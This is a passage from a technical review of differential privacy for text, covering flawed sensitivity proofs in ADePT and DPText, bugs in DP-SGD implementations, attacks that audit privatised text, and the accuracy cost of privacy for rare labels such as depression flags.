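3. The noise has a scale of 2C/ε. The densities of the same output under the two sentences can therefore differ by a factor of exp((8C/3) · ε/(2C)), which is e^(4ε/3).

The privacy loss is 4ε/3, higher than the ε stated in the theorem. At ε = 3, an observer's odds can shift by a factor of 55 instead of 20.

The error grows with the number of entries in the vector, n. A vector with C/√n in every entry has length C, but its absolute values add up to C√n. The absolute differences between it and the opposite vector add up to 2C√n, which is the true sensitivity. Krishna and colleagues did not report how many entries their vector had. For 32 to 1,024 entries, the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the one they used, and the true budget grows by the same factor, so a stated ε of 1 could be an actual ε of 32.

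A worst case might be rare, so Habernal also simulated ordinary cases. He drew 10,000 random vectors, clipped them and counted the pairs that were further apart than the noise allowed for. When the vectors were widely spread, almost every pair was too far apart, even with only 32 numbers per vector. He had no access to the trained model, so the vectors were his guess at what it produces.

The software can restore the guarantee by clipping the vector by the sum of its absolute values or by adding noise for the true sensitivity. Habernal expected either repair to lower the accuracy of classifiers trained on the output, because the noise would be much larger relative to the vector. The published accuracy figures are therefore for ADePT without the guarantee.

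Igamberdiev and Habernal corrected another leak when they rebuilt ADePT as a baseline. Krishna and colleagues had pre-trained the model, with clipping but without noise, on the same sentences it was later meant to protect. The model memorised many of them, and adding noise later did not prevent it from repeating them. Post-processing protects the output only if the decoder has never seen the private text, so Igamberdiev and Habernal pre-trained their version on public text.

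Lyu and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2020 in a method that adds Laplace noise to text representations, and Plant and colleagues repeated it in 2021. Both groups scaled the numbers in each vector and took the sensitivity to be 1. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) gives a counterexample. The vectors (0, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, …, 0) differ by 1 in each of their D places, so the sensitivity can be as large as D. The true budget is then D times the stated one, or 768 instead of 1 for a BERT vector. *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* gets the same factor by adding up the budget used for each number.

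### DPText and noise that is never negative

In DPText, which Beigi and colleagues introduced in 2019, the sensitivity was not the problem. DPText learns during training how much Laplace noise to add to a text's vector. To make the amount adjustable, the software first draws a number v from a fixed range and then converts it into noise with a formula:

noise = −b · sign(v) · ln(1 − 2|v|),

where b is the scale of the noise. This gives correct Laplace noise if v lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With b = 1, for example, v = 0.3 gives 0.92 and v = −0.3 gives −0.92.

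Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, found that DPText's published formulas draw v from between 0 and 1, a range that belongs to a different version of the formula. Because v is never negative, the noise is always positive for v up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. The code is not public, so Habernal could only suppose that the software replaces such results with zero or draws v again, and in either case the noise is never negative.

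Suppose a patient's true value is either 0 or 1 and the phone sends 0.1. The noise can only increase a value, so the true value must be 0. Because 0.1 can come from 0 but not from 1, the privacy loss is infinite, whatever ε the paper states. Three papers and a patent application relied on the faulty formula, and one of the papers applied it to BERT. Habernal investigated the formula because the classifiers' results seemed too good for such small privacy budgets.

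### A test that can only find faults

Habernal also built a test that a developer can run without reading the proof:

1. Take two artificial inputs, one with n zeros and the other with n ones.
2. Run the mechanism on one of them.
3. Round each number in the output to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, and guess the input by majority vote.
4. Repeat this 10 million times for each input, and compare how often each guess is right with how often it is wrong.

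A guess at whether the input vector was all zeros or all ones uses only the mechanism's output, so differential privacy limits its odds of being right to e^ε. If the measured odds are higher, the mechanism almost certainly breaks its guarantee. The correct Laplace mechanism stayed within the limit for vectors of 1 to 128 numbers. ADePT exceeded it, and by more for longer vectors. DPText failed at every size. Its output for a vector of ones never fell below 1, so a guess of "zeros" was never wrong.

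A mechanism that passes may still be faulty, because the majority vote is a crude attack and a better one might succeed where it fails. With a single number and correct noise at ε = 1, the guess is right 69.7% of the time, which corresponds to a measured loss of only 0.83. A mechanism with a true budget of 1.24 would have a measured loss of exactly 1 and pass.

The test also tries only two inputs, while the definition covers all of them. A program could add correct noise to every message except those that contain the word "insulin", which it sends unchanged. It would pass however often the developer repeated the test, because neither input contains that word. Ruling out such cases requires a proof, and the program must do what the proof describes.

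### What a correct proof leaves open

The word replacement mechanism moves a word's vector by a random amount and outputs the word nearest the new position. Its proof has none of these errors. Mattern and colleagues accept the proof but object that the guarantee is weak.

Replacing words one by one doesn't change the length of a text. The patient's message "I haven't slept properly in weeks and nothing seems worth doing" has 11 words, and so does its altered version. An 11-word output thus has probability 1 for this message and 0 for a one-word message, so the definition holds for the pair only with δ = 1, which any method satisfies. Developers therefore restrict the guarantee to texts of equal length. Meisenbacher and colleagues acknowledge in their 1-Diffractor paper that the number of words leaks.

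The budget also grows with the text, to nε for n words at ε each. A distance can hide this growth, because it can grow with the text while ε stays the same. Mattern and colleagues compare two pairs of sentences:

- "Today I feel great" and "I feel great today"
- the same two sentences with "and will get a coffee" after "great"

In both pairs, the only difference in style is where the writer puts "today". But the mechanism compares the sentences position by position, and moving "today" shifts every other word. The short pair differs in 4 positions and the long pair in 9. If any two different words were 1 apart, ε = 1 would allow output probabilities to differ by a factor of 55 for the short pair and 8,103 for the long one, though the published ε is 1 for both. On this view, metric differential privacy makes ε look smaller without changing what the mechanism does. Mattern and colleagues call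 it a relaxation of the guarantee, not an improvement.

Their alternative, paraphrasing with GPT-2, lets the length change, but they acknowledge that its privacy budget also grows with the number of tokens. They limit the model's word scores to between 0 and 1 and label their results with ε = 1/T, where T is the temperature, although their formula gives 2/T for each token. Their setting "ε = 10" is therefore 20 per token, or 2,000 for a paraphrase of 100 tokens.

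Supporters of metric differential privacy reply that they chose the weaker guarantee deliberately and say so. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe trading some privacy for usefulness, and they prove their result for whole sentences with the distances written out. Qu and colleagues state that the protection depends on the distance function, and Feyisetan and colleagues disclaimed any comparison with the ordinary ε from the start.

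This is a good answer to any suggestion that the guarantee is misleading by design, but a patient who sees "ε = 1" on a consent form still can't interpret the number without the distances. Even the distances can be hard to state. 1-Diffractor can use several word lists, picking one of their outputs at random, and its guarantee then depends on the largest distance between two words in any of the lists. Two words that are adjacent in one list may be thousands of places apart in another.

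### Where DP-SGD has fallen short

DP-SGD's proof is sound, but it applies to a particular procedure, and developers often run a different one. The accounting assumes that each message enters each batch at random, independently of the others. Sampling this way is slow on large datasets and produces batches of varying size, while graphics processors work best with equal ones. Many developers instead shuffle the messages once per epoch, split them into equal batches, and still report the ε for random sampling. An observer looking for a particular patient's message then knows that, if it is in the training data, one batch in every epoch must contain it.

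*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi et al., 2024) showed that the two procedures can have very different privacy budgets in a simplified version of DP-SGD. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar et al., 2024) extended this result from one epoch to several.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference with the settings of published models. Among them were those of Li and colleagues, who had shown that large language models can be fine-tuned well with DP-SGD. Their paper did not mention shuffling, but their code used the standard data loader of PyTorch, a software library, which shuffles. Annamalai and colleagues ran the noisy sums 10 million times for each group of settings, with and without a target record, and had an attacker guess which was which. The error rates give a lower bound on the true ε at 95% confidence. These are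 the largest gaps they found for three text classification tasks:

| Task | Noise multiplier σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The measured ε was clearly above the stated one in two thirds of the 101 settings tested, which also included image classifiers. But the attacker in these tests could choose the gradient of every record in the dataset, which would ruin a real model. In tests on small classifiers for images and shopping records, where the attacker controlled only the target's gradient, the measured ε always stayed below the stated one. When the attacker could also set one gradient in each batch, the measured ε for an image classifier with a stated ε of 1 was 3.46 with batches of 100 but 0.96 with batches of 1,000.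 Li and colleagues' classifiers probably leaked much less than the table suggests. Their stated ε is still not a valid guarantee, because differential privacy has to hold against the strongest attacker.

Random sampling with the same noise would make the stated budgets correct, and Chua, Kumar and colleagues describe a practical way to do it at scale with parallel computing. This fix is slower but needs no extra noise, whereas ADePT needs up to 32 times as much.

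Stevens and colleagues published a variant of DP-SGD in 2022 that reached 98.9% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST with a stated ε of 0.21. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues showed that the stated ε was too low. They used the variant to train 100,000 models on the digits and another 100,000 on the digits plus one mislabelled picture. They guessed that a model had been trained on the picture if its loss on the picture was low. They guessed this for 4.9% of the models trained with the picture and 0.17% of those trained without it. Allowing for chance, this proves that ε is above 2.79.

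The software averaged the loss over the batch before clipping, so each example's share was already divided by the batch size of 4,096. The code then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory, but the correct noise makes the model much less accurate. As with ADePT, the method's good results came partly from a wrong sensitivity.

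The software must clip each gradient before averaging them. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested a version that clips after averaging and measured an ε above 35, where the stated value was 1.27. It also reports that the official DP-SGD example for JAX, another software library, had used the same random seed for the noise on different groups of parameters. An attacker can cancel the noise when two groups receive the same noise by subtracting one group's noisy gradient from the other's.

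Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, looked for such faults in 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their method runs a program on two neighbouring datasets, using the same random numbers and holding the outputs of the noise steps fixed. Any difference outside those steps is a leak. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, calculated its average batch size from the exact number of training examples, which is private if neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record. This leak matters mainly for small datasets, and someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. In another library, a classifier took its list of possible labels from the training data. If only one patient had a rare diagnosis, the list would reveal that someone in the data had it.

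Cebere and colleagues found no problems in two other DP-SGD libraries, JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, but they warn that passing an audit does not prove that the privacy guarantee holds, for the same reasons that apply to Habernal's test.

Developers cannot rely on a hidden safety margin to absorb such faults. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that attacks on DP-SGD have demonstrated an ε within about 30% of the proven one under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker. They also added a filter that removes suspicious-looking examples during training. The proven ε stayed the same, but the measured ε fell to almost zero against attackers who could only plant an example in the training data and see the finished model. They do not know whether the filtered version is that much more private or whether existing attacks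 fail to detect the remaining leakage.

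## What a privacy budget for text means against an attacker

If the proof is correct, the stated budget is a true upper limit on what a rewritten text can reveal. But published budgets for rewritten text often run from 10 to more than 1,000, and limits that high rule out almost nothing. At ε = 10, an observer's odds can shift by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so a 1% suspicion that the patient wrote a particular message can rise to 99.6%. At ε = 1,000, the factor is about 10^434. The guarantee would still allow an observer to start with all 6 × 10^136 possible ATIS airline enquiries equally likely and end up practically certain of the right one.

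The actual leakage may be far lower than the limit set by the privacy budget, because that limit has to cover the most revealing output and the two texts that are easiest to tell apart. Adding up the budgets of single words also usually overstates the total, and generating new text from a noisy vector loses some information. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that developers should measure leakage with attacks before comparing methods. Mattern and colleagues are warier of large budgets, because text that remains useful to an honest analyst may be just as useful to an attacker.

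### Picking the source from two candidates

Li and colleagues' test, TeDA (short for Text Distinguishability Audit), gives the attacker a simple task:

1. Draw one text at random from a dataset, and a second that is very different from it in meaning.
2. Choose one of the two at random and rewrite it with the method under test.
3. Show the attacker the rewritten text and both candidates, and ask which one is the source.

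The tests used two attackers. One was a language model, Qwen3-8B, which compared the wording. The other turned the three texts into vectors with an embedding model and picked the candidate whose vector was closer in direction to the rewritten text's vector. Each test had 10,000 trials.

As in Habernal's test, differential privacy limits the odds of a correct guess to e^ε, so a success rate of p implies that ε is at least ln(p/(1 − p)), apart from a small correction for δ. A success rate of 75% implies that ε is at least 1.1, and a rate of 90% implies at least 2.2. To allow for lucky guesses, Li and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval for p.

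Even 10,000 correct answers in 10,000 trials show only that p is above about 99.95%, so the estimate can never exceed 7.54. The measured leakage of any method with a stated budget of 1,000 will therefore always be below that budget. A program that returned every text unchanged would score 7.54, so only a score well below that is evidence of privacy.

Li and colleagues tested six methods at stated budgets from 0.1 to 2,500. The texts were air travel enquiries (ATIS), film reviews (SST-2), voice assistant commands (SNIPS) and company reviews (Trustpilot).

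| Method | How it rewrites a text | What ε covers | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADePT, with corrected noise | Adds noise to a sentence vector and writes a new sentence from it | Whole text | Close to 0 |
| DP-BART | Adds noise to BART's encoding and writes a new text from it | Whole text | Close to 0 |
| DP-ST | Exchanges each subject–verb–object triple for one from public text, then rephrases | One triple | In between |
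| DP-Paraphrase | Paraphrases with GPT-2, choosing tokens at random | One token | Higher, but nearly the same at every ε |
| DP-Prompt | Paraphrases with another language model, FLAN-T5 | One token | Much higher, rising with ε |
| DP-MLM | Replaces tokens with suggestions from RoBERTa | One token | Much higher, rising with ε |

The same stated ε therefore gave very different protection depending on the method. One SNIPS command, with its original typos, was "listen to westbam alumb allergic on google music". At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned it unchanged, DP-MLM changed only the name of the artist and album, and DP-Paraphrase produced text about people on the internet.

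Part of the difference comes from the unit of the budget. DP-Prompt splits this command into 12 tokens and DP-MLM into 8, so ε = 1,000 per token gives totals of 12,000 and 8,000. But when Li and colleagues converted all the budgets for ATIS to totals per sentence, the methods ranked in the same order.

The order also stayed the same when the number of candidates changed or the two candidates were similar in meaning, although the estimates changed. Each attack caught some texts that the other missed. DP-MLM turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing". The language model matched this to the right enquiry, but the embedding attack did not. Only the embedding attack succeeded on a DP-Prompt version of "explain restriction ap 57".

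### Low leakage for the wrong reason

Li and colleagues also attacked ADePT and DP-BART from inside the program, comparing the noisy vector with the clean vectors of the two candidates. The attack improved steadily as the noise shrank, and at large budgets it came close to the 7.54 ceiling for both methods. An attacker could thus identify the source from the vectors, though not from the sentences written from them. At these budgets the patient's protection depends on the poor quality of the rewriting, and it would disappear if her phone sent the noisy vector instead of the sentence.

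DP-BART's measured leakage fell when the stated budget rose from ε = 1,000 to 2,500. The encoding was 1.6 times as strong as the noise at 1,000 and 4.1 times as strong at 2,500, so the output should have been closer to the original. But DP-BART reduces the size of the encoding before adding noise, and Li and colleagues think this reduced encoding makes BART fall back on memorised phrases when there is little noise. One review came out as "The following is a rush transcript" and another as a sentence about a friend's phone call.

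DP-Paraphrase leaked about the same amount at every ε because its output hardly depended on its input. It uses a GPT-2 model trained to paraphrase on pairs of short, simple sentences, and it kept writing sentences of that kind. For the voice command at ε = 2,500, it gave "The" a 71.6% chance of being the first word and "listen" less than 0.3%.

Losing the content also reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on texts rewritten at ε = 250, 1,000 and 2,500, then measured F1 on unaltered test texts for two tasks: recognising what a SNIPS user wanted and whether a Trustpilot review was positive. They also trained the classifier to guess the reviewer's gender, where a lower F1 means better privacy. ADePT and DP-BART reduced F1 substantially, even at budgets of 1,000 and above, and DP-BART did worse at 2,500 than at 1,000. The methods with per-token budgets kept more of the F1 on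 the intent and sentiment tasks but protected less well against the gender classifier. Measured leakage therefore predicted F1 better than the stated budget did.

The gender test trains a classifier on rewritten reviews and checks whether it can recognise gender in other, unaltered reviews. It therefore does not show whether an attacker could infer the gender of someone whose review the software had rewritten.

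### Recovering the replaced words

An attacker may want to recover the original words. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best way to guess a replaced word. Their attacker knows how the software works, including the probability of each replacement, and uses some similar text to estimate how common each word is.

Suppose the hospital receives the word "rested". The software turns "slept" into "rested" 10% of the time and "reclined" into "rested" 30% of the time, but patients write "slept" fifty times as often as "reclined". By Bayes' rule, "slept" is about 17 times as likely as "reclined" to be the original word. If the message also contains "properly" and "weeks", the odds of "slept" rise further. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how well each candidate word fits the altered words around it.

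One practical attack was tested on SanText+ and CusText+, two word replacement methods that change only the words they class as sensitive. On SST-2 at ε = 4, it recovered 50.3% of the words that CusText+ had replaced. An approximation of the best possible attack, which knows the true word frequencies, recovered 52.5%. At the same budget, the practical attack recovered about 46% more of the words CusText+ had replaced than an earlier attack that also used BERT, so the earlier result had made CusText+ look safer than it was. With only 200 similar sentences instead of 1,000, the practical attack still recovered 47.3%.

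Large language models can use much more context. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked such models to recover the original of a text altered by the Feyisetan mechanism, giving them one example of an altered text with its original. The attack succeeded if the answer contained at least one name, date, place or similar detail that the mechanism had removed. At ε = 12, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters succeeded on 72.2% of the texts, GPT-4o on 91.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 94.0%. At smaller budgets, where little of the original was left, the attack had no significant effect.

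These rates overstate the danger to the hospital's patients. The 284 texts were extracts from Wikipedia pages about events, which Pang and colleagues assumed were in the models' training data. One altered text called the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest the 31st and moved it from Copenhagen to Lewisham. The models corrected these details because they had already learned about the contest, and Claude 3 Opus even added the presenters' names, which were not in the original. A model that has never seen the patient's message would have to rely on its general knowledge of language. The test was also lenient, because recovering one detail counted as success.

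A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Pang and colleagues' attack restored fewer details from texts that DP-Prompt had paraphrased, mainly because the paraphrases still contained most of the original details and left few to restore.

### Identifying the author

The patient may care less about single words than about whether someone can tell she wrote the message. Mattern and colleagues tested this kind of attack on film reviews from IMDb and business reviews from Yelp, with ten authors in each dataset. They fine-tuned BERT to predict who wrote a review. A static attacker trains on unaltered reviews. Because the privacy method is public, an adaptive attacker can apply it to the training reviews first.

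The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The sentiment columns show how well a classifier trained on altered reviews distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. The paraphrasing budgets come from the method's formula for one token.

| Method | ε per word or token | IMDb author, static | IMDb author, adaptive | IMDb sentiment | Yelp author, static | Yelp author, adaptive | Yelp sentiment |
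|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Word replacement | 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Word replacement | 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Word replacement | 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Word replacement | 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
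| Paraphrasing | 20 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Against a static attacker, which scored 0.28, word replacement at ε = 10 seems to hide fairly well who wrote the IMDb reviews. The adaptive attacker scored 0.90. Word replacement keeps the length and word order of a text, and an attacker who has seen enough altered reviews can learn to use both.

Paraphrasing gave better protection than word replacement for a similar loss of sentiment. But increasing its budget 200-fold raised the adaptive attacker's score on IMDb only from 0.62 to 0.66. Li and colleagues later tested the same method as DP-Paraphrase, using another group's reimplementation, and its leakage was flat there too. The protection probably comes more from the paraphrasing model's style than from the random choice of words that the budget controls.

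### When the attack improves privacy

Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of attack in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*. They altered texts with four word-replacement methods, then asked language models to restore the originals after showing them three pairs of altered and original texts. They then tested whether DeBERTa could identify the author more easily from the altered texts or the restored ones.

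Every text in a dataset got the same total budget, the budget per word multiplied by the average number of words per text. Totals ranged from 7 to 6,098 across the methods and datasets. The table shows the attacker's micro-F1 for the Feyisetan mechanism, with restoration by GPT-4o mini. Ten authors wrote the Yelp reviews, and 28 Enron employees wrote the emails. On unaltered texts, the attacker's F1 was 95.0 for Yelp and 38.0 for Enron.

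| Texts | Total ε per text | Static, before | Static, after | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 208 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 73.5 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 2,086 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| Yelp | 4,172 | 55.9 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Enron | 77 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 20.9 | 12.7 |
| Enron | 770 | 11.9 | 23.1 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| Enron | 1,541 | 14.7 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 31.2 |

Restoration helped the static attacker on the Enron emails, doubling its F1 at the two larger budgets. That attacker had trained on ordinary emails, and the restored ones look more like those. The adaptive attacker did worse after restoration in every row, probably because the language model had replaced much of the author's style with its own. At the smallest budgets, the language model also had little to work from and invented most of the content, turning one email about a birthday weekend into a story about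 Collingwood football fans.

The effect depended on the language model and the replacement method. Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly helped the static attacker in most Yelp tests with the Feyisetan mechanism. With 1-Diffractor at its smallest budget on Yelp, restoring the text with GPT-4o mini raised the static attacker's F1 from 46.9 to 59.1 but lowered the adaptive attacker's from 88.4 to 80.8.

Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that developers run the restoration themselves and release only its output. This is post-processing, so it cannot weaken the guarantee. It also changes the length of the text, whereas word replacement alone would reveal the original length. For the guarantee to hold, the examples in the prompt must come from public data, because they contain original texts, and, as with ADePT, the model must not have been trained on the private messages.

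The benefit may come with a loss of accuracy. On posts from a mental health forum, a classifier for four kinds of concern had an F1 of 71.8 on unaltered posts and 63.4 after word replacement at the strictest setting. Restoring the altered posts with GPT-4o mini lowered it further, to 53.5. On the same forum's posts, the adaptive attacker's F1 for identifying who wrote each post was 23.9 in almost every test, but it did no better on unaltered posts. It was naming the most frequent author every time, so its failure on altered posts is not evidence that they were private.

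### What an attack can add to a proof

A successful attack proves a lower limit on a method's ε. If an attacker picks the right source 99% of the time, ε is at least 4.6, and nobody can dismiss a large stated budget as merely a loose bound. Attacks can also compare methods whose budgets use different units, which is useful because no formula converts a budget per token into a comparable budget per text without a large error.

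A failed attack supports the more favourable reading of a large budget, but only for the texts and attackers tested. Like Habernal's test, TeDA can miss a program that exposes a few people. Its estimate is an average over pairs of texts, so a program that returned one message in a hundred unchanged and replaced the rest with random words would score zero.

Running more trials only slightly improves an attack's estimate when the budget is large. With a million trials, the highest possible leakage estimate rises from 7.54 to about 12. Measuring a leakage of 1,000 would take more than 10^434 trials, so no attack can confirm that a budget of that size is accurate.

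The result also depends on how much text the test includes. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) measured the privacy and usefulness of rewritten texts on five subsamples of different sizes from each of four large datasets. The methods' results changed with the number of texts and the budget, so a small test cannot show how well a method would protect a large archive. Attackers may also improve during the decades that a hospital might keep altered messages. In Pang and colleagues' tests, newer and larger models usually recovered more. A small proven ε would limit later attackers as well.

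Measured leakage can also change while the stated budget stays the same. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026) asked 294 people to choose between privatised versions of the same text and used the answers to retrain the part of DP-BART that writes the new text. They kept the noise and the budgets (ε = 250, 750 and 1,500) the same. The new outputs were closer in meaning to the originals, most clearly at ε = 250, and protection against classifiers that guess the author or the author's gender was similar or better. But a text closer in meaning to its source is probably also easier to match to it. The near-zero leakage that TeDA found for DP-BART therefore applies to the version Li and colleagues tested, and a developer who improves the writing would have to measure leakage again.

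## What the same protection costs in F1

Most of the accuracy figures for the four kinds of noise come from balanced tasks such as film reviews, where about half the labels are positive. On these tasks the loss can look small. With gradient noise at ε = 1, for example, RoBERTa loses less than two points of accuracy. The hospital's task is harder, because perhaps only one message in 20 indicates depression, and a program that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate.

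### A rare label under randomised response

Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 training messages are truly "yes" and each label goes through randomised response. At ε = 1, this flips 26.9% of the labels. About 366 of the 500 true "yes" labels stay "yes", but 2,555 of the 9,500 "no" labels become "yes". Only 12.5% of the messages labelled "yes" are then truly "yes".

| ε | Labels flipped | True "yes" still marked "yes" | "No" wrongly marked "yes" | Share of "yes" marks that are right | The same share if half the messages were "yes" |
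|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 311 | 3,587 | 8.0% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 366 | 2,555 | 12.5% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 476 | 451 | 51.4% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 497 | 64 | 88.7% | 99.3% |

Even at ε = 3, which gives weak protection, nearly half the "yes" marks are wrong.

RRWithPrior, which maximises the chance that each reported label is right, does worse here. If the prior gives a message a 5% chance of being "yes", always reporting "no" is right 95% of the time, while two-way randomised response at ε = 1 is right 73.1% of the time. RRWithPrior therefore reports "no" for every such message until ε exceeds ln 19, or about 2.9, so these labels are 95% accurate but contain no information about depression.

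### The threshold correction

The hospital knows the flip rate q, so it can undo part of the damage with the same subtraction and division that recover a group's size from a randomised survey. For a single message,

true probability = (noisy probability − q)/(1 − 2q).

At ε = 1, a classifier trained on the noisy labels might give a message a 40% probability of "yes". The corrected probability is (0.40 − 0.269)/0.462, or 28%. The correction is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget.

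A noisy probability of 0.5 corrects to exactly 0.5, so the correction doesn't change which messages a hospital flags if its threshold is 50%. But the best threshold for F1 is usually lower. F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged messages, divided by the sum of the number flagged and the number that are truly "yes". Flagging one more message whose true probability is p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1.

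If the best achievable F1 is 0.55, the hospital should flag every message with a true probability above 27.5%, which corresponds to a noisy probability of 39.6%. If it applied the 27.5% threshold to the noisy probabilities instead, it would flag every message with a true probability above 1.3%, because even a message that is certainly "no" has a noisy probability of 26.9%.

The hospital must also correct the scores it measures on noisy validation labels. With 10,000 such labels at ε = 1, a perfect classifier would appear to have an F1 of 0.21 instead of 1, and a program that always answers "yes" would appear to have 0.45 instead of about 0.10. To correct the count of correct "yes" answers, the hospital subtracts q times the number of flagged messages and divides by 1 − 2q. It can estimate the total number of true "yes" labels in the same way, with a typical error of about 96 on a true total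 of 500.

The correction cannot restore lost information. It keeps the messages in the same order, so a depressed patient's message stays below any that the classifier wrongly ranked higher. It also magnifies random error, as in the survey, especially for rare labels. If half the messages in a group are truly "yes", the corrected estimate of that share at ε = 1 is as uncertain as one from 4.7 times fewer clean labels. The factor is about 20 if the true share is 5%, and about 94 if it is 1%. At a 5% share, the hospital's 10,000 noisy labels may give an estimate only as precise as one from about 500 clean labels.

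The formula also assumes that the classifier's noisy probabilities are accurate, which is not true if BERT has begun to memorise individual wrong labels. With more than two labels, the hospital subtracts the chance of reporting a particular wrong label from each noisy probability, then divides by the chance of keeping the true label minus that same chance. This correction does not work for altered words, noisy vectors or noisy gradients, because they have no known flip rate.

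### Clipping and rare classes

Adding noise to gradients doesn't change the labels, but it can still harm rare classes. Suppose a batch has 2,000 messages, 100 of them "yes", and the model still gets most of the "yes" messages wrong. Their gradients are therefore long, say 10 each, while the other 1,900 have a length of 0.5. If the gradients within each group point the same way, they sum to a length of 1,000 for the "yes" messages and 950 for the rest. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the first sum to 100 and leaves the second unchanged. In a batch of 100 messages, the gradients of the five "yes" messages would sum to at most 5, while the noise in the same direction would have a standard deviation of about 1.

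Developers often give a rare label more weight in the loss. For a single yes-or-no label, this does little in DP-SGD, because the weight lengthens the gradient and clipping shortens it again.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) reported that, in sentiment analysis of tweets, DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for users who wrote in African-American English. Accuracy also tended to fall most in classes where the non-private model was already weak. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes a test on handwritten digits in which one digit was underrepresented. At ε = 6.55, accuracy fell by 7 points on the well-represented digits and by 68 points on the underrepresented one, whose average gradient length was over 100.

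Researchers disagree about how imbalanced the data must be before privacy hurts minority groups more. *Neither Private Nor Fair* (2020) reports large losses for minority groups even with a loose privacy guarantee and almost balanced data. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), the researchers removed some of the pictures of cars from CIFAR-10 and trained at ε = 8. With half or a quarter of the cars left, the private models recognised cars as well as non-private models with the same overall accuracy. The private models were much worse only when a tenth of the cars were left. The 2020 paper on disparate impact also found that the minority did not always lose more on two datasets about people.

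These findings conflict less than they seem to. The car test compared private models with equally weak non-private ones, so it left out the loss in overall accuracy, which the hospital would also face. The hospital's data is also more imbalanced, with 19 "no" messages for every "yes", while the other classes in the car test were at most ten times as large. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports both causes theoretically. In its analysis, the error due to privacy shrinks as a group's share of the data grows, and classes with longer gradients lose more to clipping.

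### An early test with BERT

Wunderlich, Bernau and colleagues (2021), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-Off in Differentially Private Hierarchical Text Classification*, trained BERT and two simpler networks with gradient noise to sort product descriptions, Reuters news and Wikipedia introductions into trees of categories. They measured accuracy and a hierarchical F-score, which gives credit for partly correct predictions. If a product belongs under electronics, computers and laptops, and the classifier chooses electronics, computers and tablets, two of the three levels match. The hierarchical F-score is then 0.67, while accuracy counts the prediction as wrong.

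On the product data, the hierarchical scores fell less than accuracy as the noise increased. So an F-score can also make the drop in performance look smaller, depending on which mistakes it penalizes less.

On all three datasets, Wunderlich and colleagues could reduce a membership inference attack to guessing while losing less than 20% of accuracy. But some of the privacy budgets that achieved this were very large. For one network trained on the products, the attack failed even at ε = 33,731, which guarantees nothing against a better attack. On two of the datasets, BERT lost more accuracy than the other networks. They trained it privately in batches of only 32 or 64 texts, before researchers had found that DP-SGD needs much larger ones, so this result is weak evidence of how BERT would perform today.

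### Diagnosis codes at ε = 2 to 6

Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, tested a task much closer to the hospital's. Hospitals assign ICD-9 codes, which come from a standard list of diagnoses, to each patient's stay for billing and statistics. The training set had 44,778 notes from intensive care patients, and the model had to choose among the 50 most frequent codes, with an average of 4.5 per note. Every final classifier was a one-billion-parameter LLaMA language model fine-tuned with LoRA.

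Dufour and Duncan compared three private methods:

- Direct training uses DP-SGD on the classifier itself.
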